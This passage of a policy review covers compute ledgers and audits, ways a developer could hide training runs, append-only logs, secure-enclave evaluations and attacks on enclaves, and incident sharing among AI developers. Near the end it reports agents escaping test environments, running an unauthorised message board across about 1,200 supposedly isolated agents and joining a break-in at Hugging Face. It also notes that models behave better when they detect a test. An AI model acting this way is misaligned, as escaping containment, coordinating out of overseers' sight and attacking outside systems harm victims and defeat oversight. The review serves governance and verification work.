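Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If, hypothetically, another 10% of its research compute went to such work, a competitor with the same projects could report 11% by counting half of it as safety, or 16% by counting all of it. Customers and politicians would probably read the higher number as a sign of a more careful company.

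Common definitions would prevent such comparisons. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. Because they want it for limiting the compute that companies may spend on making models more capable, they would rather classify harmless work as capability work than leave useful capability research outside the limit. A government that wanted to reward safety research might accept the opposite error. The same work could therefore need two labels, which is another reason to record projects in detail and total the compute in each category later.

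Chan and colleagues would also separate the compute that models use inside the company from the compute that serves customers. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, AI may be taking over more of the research. This would be hard to see in a total for all inference, which also rises with sales.

### What a shared ledger would add

A common rule makes developers' figures comparable but doesn't verify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check the totals or detect a run that a developer left out. Some of that checking could come from a shared ledger, a set of compute records in common categories that an outside body holds or audits for several developers.

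*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent design, in which each company would log every job on its chips. An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and datasets, and any AI agent that started it. An entry for customer use would replace the code and datasets with the model and the number of tokens, and would note whether the company later used the conversation for training. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much of its capacity was idle.

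The company would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor had checked it. Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company claims do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. A big training run mislabeled as one of these projects would have a good chance of appearing in the sample.

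Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure puts 64% of all compute into capability research and 4% into research that does not improve capabilities. That 4% would be about 6% of research compute, so a company could truthfully publish either figure, and the second would make it look more generous. Dean and Larsen believe strong auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If they mean 6% of total compute, the possible error is larger than the entire 4% category. Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing the same proposal on their blog, admit they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

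The auditor could compare a developer's own log with cloud providers' records. Suppose a developer declares 30 million chip-hours at a provider that billed it for 34 million. The missing 4 million could come from idle machines, failed jobs or a training run the developer left out. The provider usually can't tell which, because it knows how long it rented out the chips but may not know what they computed. *Hardware-Level Governance* criticises a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, for assuming that cloud providers could reliably identify training runs for the government.

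Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have a conflict of interest, since they both rent out chips and develop their own models. A developer would not want a competitor to reconcile its accounts, so an outside auditor would have to do it. For data centres that a developer owns, the auditor could use chip purchase records and electricity bills.

### Proving that no room is left

An auditor can sometimes rule out a large hidden training run without knowing what every job did, by showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for. Suppose a provider rents 20,000 of the chips from the earlier example to one developer for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the auditor has confirmed what the chips did for 37 million chip-hours, only 6.2 million are left, which seems too few for that run.

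But a developer with something to hide would try to use its chips efficiently. At 60% utilisation the same run takes only 4.6 million chip-hours, so the auditor must confirm at least 38.6 million, or 89% of the total. Idle time makes this harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the chips were idle.

Checking each provider separately could miss a run that the developer splits between them. Suppose the developer rents the same capacity from a second provider, and 4 million hours remain unexplained at each. Neither gap is large enough for the run, but together they total 8 million hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. The risk of split runs is the best argument for pooling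 the accounts, because only someone who sees the accounts from all of a developer's providers can add up the missing hours.

A ledger that covers only frontier developers would probably leave out most of the world's chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. The ledger could account for the capacity its members declare, but it couldn't rule out a run on chips that a member rented secretly or that belong to someone else.

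### Checking records against the chips

An auditor who distrusts the logs needs evidence from the machines or from the people who run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into checking that declared work was what the developer claimed and checking that no work went undeclared. The second includes looking for hidden data centres, which even complete accounts from the known ones would not reveal. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three that depend on people. Scher and Thiergart describe several of the same methods and add others.

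| Method | What it could check | Readiness according to its designers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the declared chips exist and stay in place | Could start now if inspectors can enter |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | False or missing declarations | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Whether the chips can join a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
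| Power meters and other sensors | Whether activity in the building fits the declared jobs | Could suit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Could suit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Records made by the chips themselves | What each chip did | Some security features are common, but insecure chips may need replacing |

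A direct way to account for compute is to measure a data centre's power use with sensors outside the chips. An auditor would estimate from this how much work the data centre did, then compare the estimate with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues list what this method still needs, including sensors and sealed server cases that the data centre's owner can't tamper with, and a reliable way to predict how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw. Without that prediction, an auditor can't tell whether a declared job ran inefficiently or ran efficiently alongside a hidden one.

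Measurements inside the chip could be more precise. A chip could record its activity and sign the record with a secret key, so that an auditor could check which chip produced the record and whether anyone had changed it. Scher and Thiergart discuss using such keys to prove where a chip is, and warn that anyone who extracts the key could fake the location. A stolen key would also let a developer fake activity records. Secure enclaves could help protect the key and the record, but Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to evade on-chip methods until engineers make substantial progress.

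Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also suggest limiting the links between groups of chips, so that 128 chips, for example, might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. An auditor would then have fewer hours to explain and would not need to read any code.

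A verifier could check a declared job in more detail by repeating part of it on other machines and comparing the results. This requires the developer's code and data, so the machines have to be somewhere that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart describe this as difficult and say that the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of research first, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

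Both reports assume that the cheater is a government with plenty of money and experts. A developer that lies to an auditor in its own country risks fines, and any engineer who knows about the lie could report it. Matched cloud bills, site visits and whistleblower protections already exist, and may therefore be enough for a first ledger among companies. Signed chip records would matter more if governments used the ledger to enforce a treaty.

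### What rivals could learn

A complete ledger could reveal a developer's release plans and the scale of its research. Growth in compute for customers could also reveal its sales, and the names of code files and datasets could reveal its research methods. An outside auditor might need all of this information, but the other members don't.

Reporting only a total for the whole group would hide much about each developer's compute use, but less in a small group. If there are only two members, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With five members, subtraction gives only the combined figure for the other four, though a sudden jump would still show that one of them had begun a large run.

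Percentages are safer to publish than amounts. Anthropic's 6% doesn't reveal how many chips it has or how large its next model will be. Outsiders can combine a percentage with estimates of total compute, such as Epoch's, but the result is too rough to show how large a particular run was. Outsiders can already roughly estimate the totals, so competitors would probably learn more from a ledger about how each developer divides its compute than about how much it has.

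Publishing figures six months late would protect plans that are still secret, because a three-month training run would be over before it appeared in them. But a regulator that received the figures that late could not ask questions before the model's release, and Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would do little to help slow development if they arrived after the run had finished. The ledger could send detailed records promptly to an auditor, give the regulator early notice of large runs, and release only late totals to other members. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other about their capacity, so the members would need to agree on the delay and the level of detail before sending any records.

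## Technical trials of sharing proof without sharing secrets

A shared ledger, log store or evaluator normally works only if developers let an outsider see their secrets. In a safety evaluation, the developer won't hand over its weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The evaluator won't reveal its questions, because the developer could train its next model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

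Evaluators usually send their test questions through the developer's own interface. The developer could read every question, so evaluators rely on its promise not to keep them. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator its frontier weights so that the questions could stay secret from the developer. Logs raise a similar problem, because a developer might be willing to prove that its record of one incident is genuine but not to let anyone read the rest of the log.

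Cryptography can help with both problems. The method with the longest record in everyday use protects a public list of website certificates.

### How rival companies keep a log of certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, stating that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites. Someone then used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

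Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and other companies, some of which compete in selling web security or certificates. Certificate authorities submit each new certificate to several logs, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission. Chrome requires proof from at least two logs with different operators.

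A log protects its entries with a hash function, which here turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

The guide *Certificate Transparency* (2026) uses an example with four certificates. The log hashes each certificate to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It joins H1 and H2 and hashes the result, then does the same with H3 and H4. Finally, it joins and hashes those two results. The final hash, called the root, depends on every certificate below it. The log signs and publishes the root.

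Someone who has the third certificate can check that the log contains it without downloading the others:

1. The checker hashes the certificate to get H3.
2. The log supplies H4, and the checker hashes H3 and H4 together.
3. The log supplies the combined hash of the first two certificates, and the checker hashes it with the result of the second step.
4. If the final result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

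The proof took two hashes for four certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so

hashes in a proof ≈ log₂(number of entries)

A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log with a billion needs about 30.

A similar check shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log expands from four certificates to eight. The checker kept the old root, and the log supplies the combined hash of the four new certificates. If hashing the two together gives the new root, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The same method works for logs of other sizes but needs a few more hashes.

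These proofs don't show whether a certificate should exist. According to MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, auditors check that the log behaves properly, while monitors look through it for wrong certificates. A university could run a monitor that searches for every certificate with the university's name and compares the results with the ones the university requested. Companies run some monitors for themselves and others as subscription services, and individuals can run their own, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency.

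A dishonest log could show one version to a bank's monitor and another to the bank's customers. Laurie, who helped design the system, explains in a draft standard that people can detect this by comparing the roots they received, but it can go unnoticed if they don't. A second weakness is that logs take time to add a certificate, so they first issue a signed receipt, which browsers accept. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that the receipt is only a promise to add the certificate, so a browser that checks nothing else is trusting the log to add it.

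### Bad certificates and broken logs

The logs have exposed serious mistakes. In September 2015, Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had created it during a test. Google later required Symantec to log all its certificates, and browsers eventually stopped trusting the old ones.

Another mistake remained in public view for more than a year before it drew attention. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare uses the address for a service that helps computers find websites, so an impostor could have learned which sites people visit. Zhang's *Incident Report*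 (2025) brought the certificates to public attention on 3 September 2025, nineteen months after Fina issued the first one, when three were still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it learned of the problem from outsiders even though it runs certificate logs and sells security services.

The logs also fail. In 2016 a Google log missed its 24-hour deadline for adding some certificates, and Google closed it to new ones. In 2020 attackers used a flaw in management software to break into the servers of a DigiCert log, and DigiCert retired the log because the attackers might have obtained its signing key. In 2021 a single wrong bit in another DigiCert log left its entries inconsistent with a root it had already signed. DigiCert couldn't quietly correct the error, because the logs are designed to prevent that, so it stopped adding to that log.

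Websites kept working through these failures because their certificates were in more than one log. The standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), includes a section on how to shut down a log. A group of AI developers that relied on a single log keeper would have no backup if that keeper failed.

### The same method for AI logs

Certificates are public, but a developer could use the same method for private records. Suppose its agents produce a million log entries a day. Each night the developer calculates the 32-byte root and sends it to an outside body, which learns nothing from it about what the agents did. If an agent breaks into another company on Tuesday and investigators arrive on Friday, the developer can hand over the relevant entries with 20 hashes for each. The investigators then know, without seeing any other entries, that nobody has edited these since Tuesday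 night. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its hash.

This would be a big improvement on the plain text files that most agents write to, and it would cost very little. But it would prove only that the records haven't been altered since each night's root was calculated. If the developer's software recorded the wrong command, the log would preserve that error. The developer could also edit an entry before calculating the root, or never record the event.

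Certificate Transparency gets nearly complete records because browsers reject certificates without log receipts, making unlogged certificates useless to customers. Agent logs have no equivalent check. A developer could add one to its own systems by having internal servers refuse any command that arrives without a log receipt. Cloud providers and business customers could require receipts too. These checks would not help when an agent breaks into an outside company, because the victim's server wasn't supposed to let the agent in at all. Investigators would still need to compare the developer's log with the victim's.

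### Secure enclaves and attestation

In the most advanced trials, secure enclaves let people test a model without seeing it, which append-only logs can't do. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted in memory so that the computer's owner can't read them. The two sides put the model and the questions into the enclave, and only the results come out.

Each side has to be sure that the enclave runs the software it agreed to. Otherwise, the machine's owner could substitute a program that copies everything. The check is called remote attestation, and Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

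1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the basic start-up code to the evaluation program.
3. A participant sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old report.
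4. The participant checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. If they match, it sends its data over an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what software it represents. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, so that an independent expert can confirm which code produced the hash. A single honest expert who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

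Evaluations are harder than this because each side also brings private code. The developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the privacy software PySyft, lets each side hide parts of its code. The other side can accept code it can't read because the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

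### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial on an AI chip with an enclave used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a public 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential tests. The evaluator could see the model's design, which would be unacceptable for a secret model.

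The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the remaining 96% of the time writing, reading and approving the code. The pilot used only five rows of data, so it provides little evidence about the resources a full evaluation would need.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the 2024 pilot missed its main goal because neither organisation risked a confidential asset. Two trials in 2026 did put confidential assets at risk. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them in August on behalf of Google DeepMind, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Both trials tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation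 Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

| | Google | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
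| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Questions and answers | No | Yes |
| Google's code for running the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Results | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its trial and that nobody published a safety score. The trial therefore tested the method publicly without revealing how the model scored.

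Google hasn't published the model's size or how long the evaluation took. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so at two bytes per parameter it could have had at most about 40 billion parameters. Google describes it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it was already a year old. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure in the trial.

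The trial also fell short of its own design in ways that all favour Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not confirm what every part did. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. The enclave was meant to hide the questions from Google, but it ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. This is still better protection than a promise not to look, because reading the questions would have taken deliberate effort and more people would have known about it. But it is weaker than "cryptographic guarantee" suggests. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would fix the last two problems, but outsiders still couldn't check all the code.

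### Connecting a test result to the product

A developer could pass an evaluation with one model and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at Cambridge that would let customers detect this. One enclave hashes the model, runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the hash to the score. When a customer later sends a question, a second enclave checks that its model has the same hash or is the original of the compressed copy that was tested. The customer receives the answer with proof of which audit applies to it. The signed statements go into a public append-only log, so a developer can't quietly withdraw an old one.

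Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used Amazon enclaves that ran on ordinary processors and had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed each parameter to four bits. They asked the model 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and compared its performance in the enclave with its performance on other hardware.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
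|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Most of the difference arises because the processor is slower than the graphics chip. The model ran only 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of processor cores outside it, but the enclave roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger machine.

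At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the graphics chip. That is tolerable for a short list of questions, but the hacking tests that Dubois and colleagues ran allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which would take about 16 days at this speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips with enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, while Nvidia's figure implies almost no extra cost. Measurements in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) support the lower figure. In tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters, the protection added less than 7% overhead for typical questions and almost none for the largest model.

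### What could go wrong inside the chip

Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire. Attacks on the hardware suggest that the cloud provider might be able to compromise an enclave without the manufacturer's help. Schnabl and colleagues list several known types, including side channels and memory aliasing. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect evidence such as timing. Memory aliasing causes a processor to use the same piece of memory under two addresses.

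In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always had the same encrypted form, which revealed enough to extract the signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation report and make an unprotected machine look like an enclave. The team showed that the attack also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because those chips depend on the processor beside them.

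Chip makers say they don't guarantee that their enclaves protect against this attack. It requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers lack but the data centre's owner has. In the Gemini trials, the owner was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions. Google would be risking its whole cloud business to read a list of test prompts, so the danger seems small. It would be much larger for a government's classified weapons tests, or for a developer asked to load its best model into a rival's data centre.

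Running the same evaluation on chips from several manufacturers would make the result more believable, because an attacker would have to forge every report. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes leaks more likely, since breaking into one enclave is enough to expose the model and the test questions.

Enclaves also don't fully contain a dangerous model. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. That seems optimistic, because the hashes describe the software as the machine loaded it, and they themselves explain that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the chip had signed the report. A model that found a similar way in could presumably do the same. After the break-ins of 2026, an evaluator would be unwise to treat an attestation report as a substitute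 for watching the agent.

### Larger models and more participants

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which appeared before the Gemini trials, argues that confidential evaluation must become significantly more efficient before it is practical for frontier models. The most obvious obstacle is size. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Storing it would take at least 25 chips like the one in the trial, and running it would take more. All of the chips would have to prove their identity and encrypt the traffic between them. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of that traffic could reveal how the model works.

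Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined to develop enclaves for evaluating frontier models. The US standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

The human steps were again the slowest part in 2026. Trask and colleagues blame legal agreements and code review, which are the coordination costs in the earlier formula. Pooling could reduce them. If five developers each negotiate separately with three evaluators, they need 15 sets of contracts and code reviews. If all eight accept the same software and terms, each reviews them only once, and smaller organisations could rely on a reviewer they trust. But a fault in the shared software would then expose everyone's secrets at once.

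The trials covered models and test questions, but the same equipment could in principle search several developers' logs. A program in an enclave could look for outside addresses that agents from more than one company had contacted and report only the matches, so no developer would see another's records. The law might still treat this as pooling people's data, even if the data were encrypted. The Dutch banks' scheme failed even though it used codes in place of names.

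### Computing on secrets without trusting a chip

Two other methods rely on mathematics and need no special hardware. In secret-sharing computation, each participant splits its data into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers. Suppose three developers want to know their total compute, and the first has used 5 units. It splits this into 40, −52 and 17, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their own figures. Each developer adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to the group's total. As long as no two of them share any other information, nobody learns more about anyone's figure than the total reveals.

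Addition takes little computation, so a group could use this method for industry totals now. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 200-word answer would take most of a day.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer first publishes a kind of hash of its model. It can then prove that this model produced a certain answer, without revealing the weights. But the developer has to run the model on the question, so the proof doesn't hide the question from the developer. This makes the method more useful for showing that a developer didn't swap models than for running a secret test.

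The proofs are short and easy to check but slow to make. In 2024, zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, did the same for the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to model size, each run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove. Schnabl and colleagues rejected such proofs for their prototype because they were orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. Both methods are getting faster, but for now a developer that wants to test a large model confidentially has to trust the security of the chip it runs on.

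### What researchers still consider unsolved

More than 100 researchers and officials agreed on a list of research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They consider secure evaluation possible in principle but say developers have built much less of it than they could. They also say that nobody has settled how much access each kind of evaluation requires or how the results should affect a developer's decisions about risk, and that efficient systems for providing that access still need a lot of engineering.

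Another problem on their list is that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A double-blind evaluation hides the questions from the company but not from the model. If a question looks like a test, the enclave may accurately record better behaviour than the model usually shows.

The methods differ most in whom they require the participants to trust:

| Method | What it proves | What it hides | Whom one must still trust | Readiness |
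|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | An entry is in the log and nobody has changed it since | Nothing in the certificate logs, but all the entries if the owner publishes only the root | Whoever writes the entries, and enough outsiders to compare roots | In daily use for certificates, easy to adapt for AI |
| Secure enclave | Approved software ran on the model and questions loaded into it | Weights from the evaluator, questions from the developer | The chip maker, the machine's owner and the author of any code nobody inspected | Tried on one small commercial model |
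| Enclave with a public log of results | The model a customer is using has a particular test result | The same, plus the customer's questions | The chip maker and the machine's owner | Prototype with 8 billion parameters |
| Secret-sharing computation | Little by itself, though stronger versions can detect cheating | Every participant's data | Enough participants not to collude | Practical for totals, very slow for language models |
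| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a particular answer | Weights, but not questions from the developer | No chip maker or machine owner, only the mathematics and the software | Research systems, minutes per answer for mid-sized models |

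## Threat and incident records exchanged among AI developers

Rival developers already warn one another about attacks and dangerous behaviour under a legal agreement that lets each sender choose what to reveal. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum had signed it by March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

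### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or training data that someone has tampered with.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A notice might describe the likely attackers, their methods or the technical traces they leave.
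- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

A notice about a capability is probably the hardest to send, because rivals may learn from it what an unreleased model can do. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers such a capability can keep it to itself.

The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers settling the scope and the legal protections. Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use a jailbreak reported by a rival to improve their own safeguards or tests, but not to plan a competing product. That limit is hard to follow, because a company can't easily ignore what it has learned about a rival's next model when planning its own. The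 Forum says its procedures protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, but its announcements don't explain how it would detect misuse.

The Forum's February 2026 report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, covers the first year of the exchange. Members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to join a trial.

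This account comes from the body that runs the exchange, and it contains no figures. It doesn't give the number of notices, the number of members that sent any, the time warnings took to arrive or the number of faults recipients fixed. The May brief adds that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but describes none of them. Gordon and colleagues' theory predicts that members who may choose how much to share will share nothing. The Forum's report is evidence that at least some members do share, but it doesn't show whether one or two account for most of the sharing. The Forum could answer that without revealing secrets by publishing the number of notices and the number of members that sent at least one.

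### Warnings about copied models

The best-documented use of the exchange is against a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals that copy their models by distillation. Copying a model this way breaks the terms of service and requires sending it a very large number of questions.

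Pooling should help because a copier can spread its questions over several companies. Suppose each company investigates any group of accounts that sends more than a million suspicious questions a month. A copier that sends 900,000 to each of three companies stays below every limit but collects 2.7 million answers. If the companies compare the accounts' payment details or internet addresses, they can see that one customer is responsible.

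OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. An anonymous source told reporters that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the cooperation as an effort to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models.

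The companies also have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that when a strong Chinese model appeared in July, senior American officials mostly described copying as theft and unfair competition. When the Forum announced its agreement, it had described the scope as narrow and the purpose as managing risks to national security and public safety.

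Companies seem to share readily when a threat comes from outside the group and costs all of them money. The chemical industry's record is consistent with this, since members of Responsible Care apparently cut accidents at their own plants but not pollution. Distillation notices are also easier to send than most, because the sender is the victim and admits no fault, and a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how its model works. A developer reporting that its agent broke into another company has to admit a failure that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Sharing distillation notices is therefore weak evidence that developers would report their own accidents as willingly.

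### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of lessons, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of stopping an incident and repairing the damage. A shared log would need different contents for each activity. The last column below lists those contents, inferred from the Forum's definitions.

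| Activity | Who needs the record | What a shared log would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Other developers and researchers | The pattern of behaviour, the conditions in which it appeared and the defence that worked |
| Incident reporting | A government authority | Dates, the model, who was harmed, how the developer found out, and what it still doesn't know |
| Incident response | The developer's staff, outside experts and the victims | Every action in order, which agent took it, the systems it reached and the access keys it used |

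The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the last row. OpenAI's staff traced their agents' activity and asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack. Each company had recorded one side of the same event. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could trace to a developer, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI first. GovAI recommends that reporting laws require more reliable attribution of this kind.

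The Forum's agreement alone would not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face is not one of the six members. Developers can warn one another quickly and still fail to warn the company their agents are attacking.

Records also have to reach someone who acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own review, the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI researchers told outside investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A notice about this pattern in May, two months before the attack, would have been useful to other developers.

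The Forum and GovAI disagree about whether developers should have to report early signs like these. The Forum wants sharing of near misses to be voluntary, because it fears that broad legal duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and discourage candour. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities about the July attack, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with the industry.

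The Forum represents companies that would have to write the reports, though its worry about volume is reasonable when one test can launch tens of thousands of agents. But voluntary sharing is unlikely to capture near misses, since nobody outside the company knows they happened. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this makes them the most valuable records. A workable compromise might require individual reports of serious near misses and only periodic counts of the rest.

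### What the investigators received from OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the fullest public evidence of what investigators can establish from agent records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

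| Record | What the investigators had | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files | Messages sent by other routes, and any entries that agents had changed or deleted |
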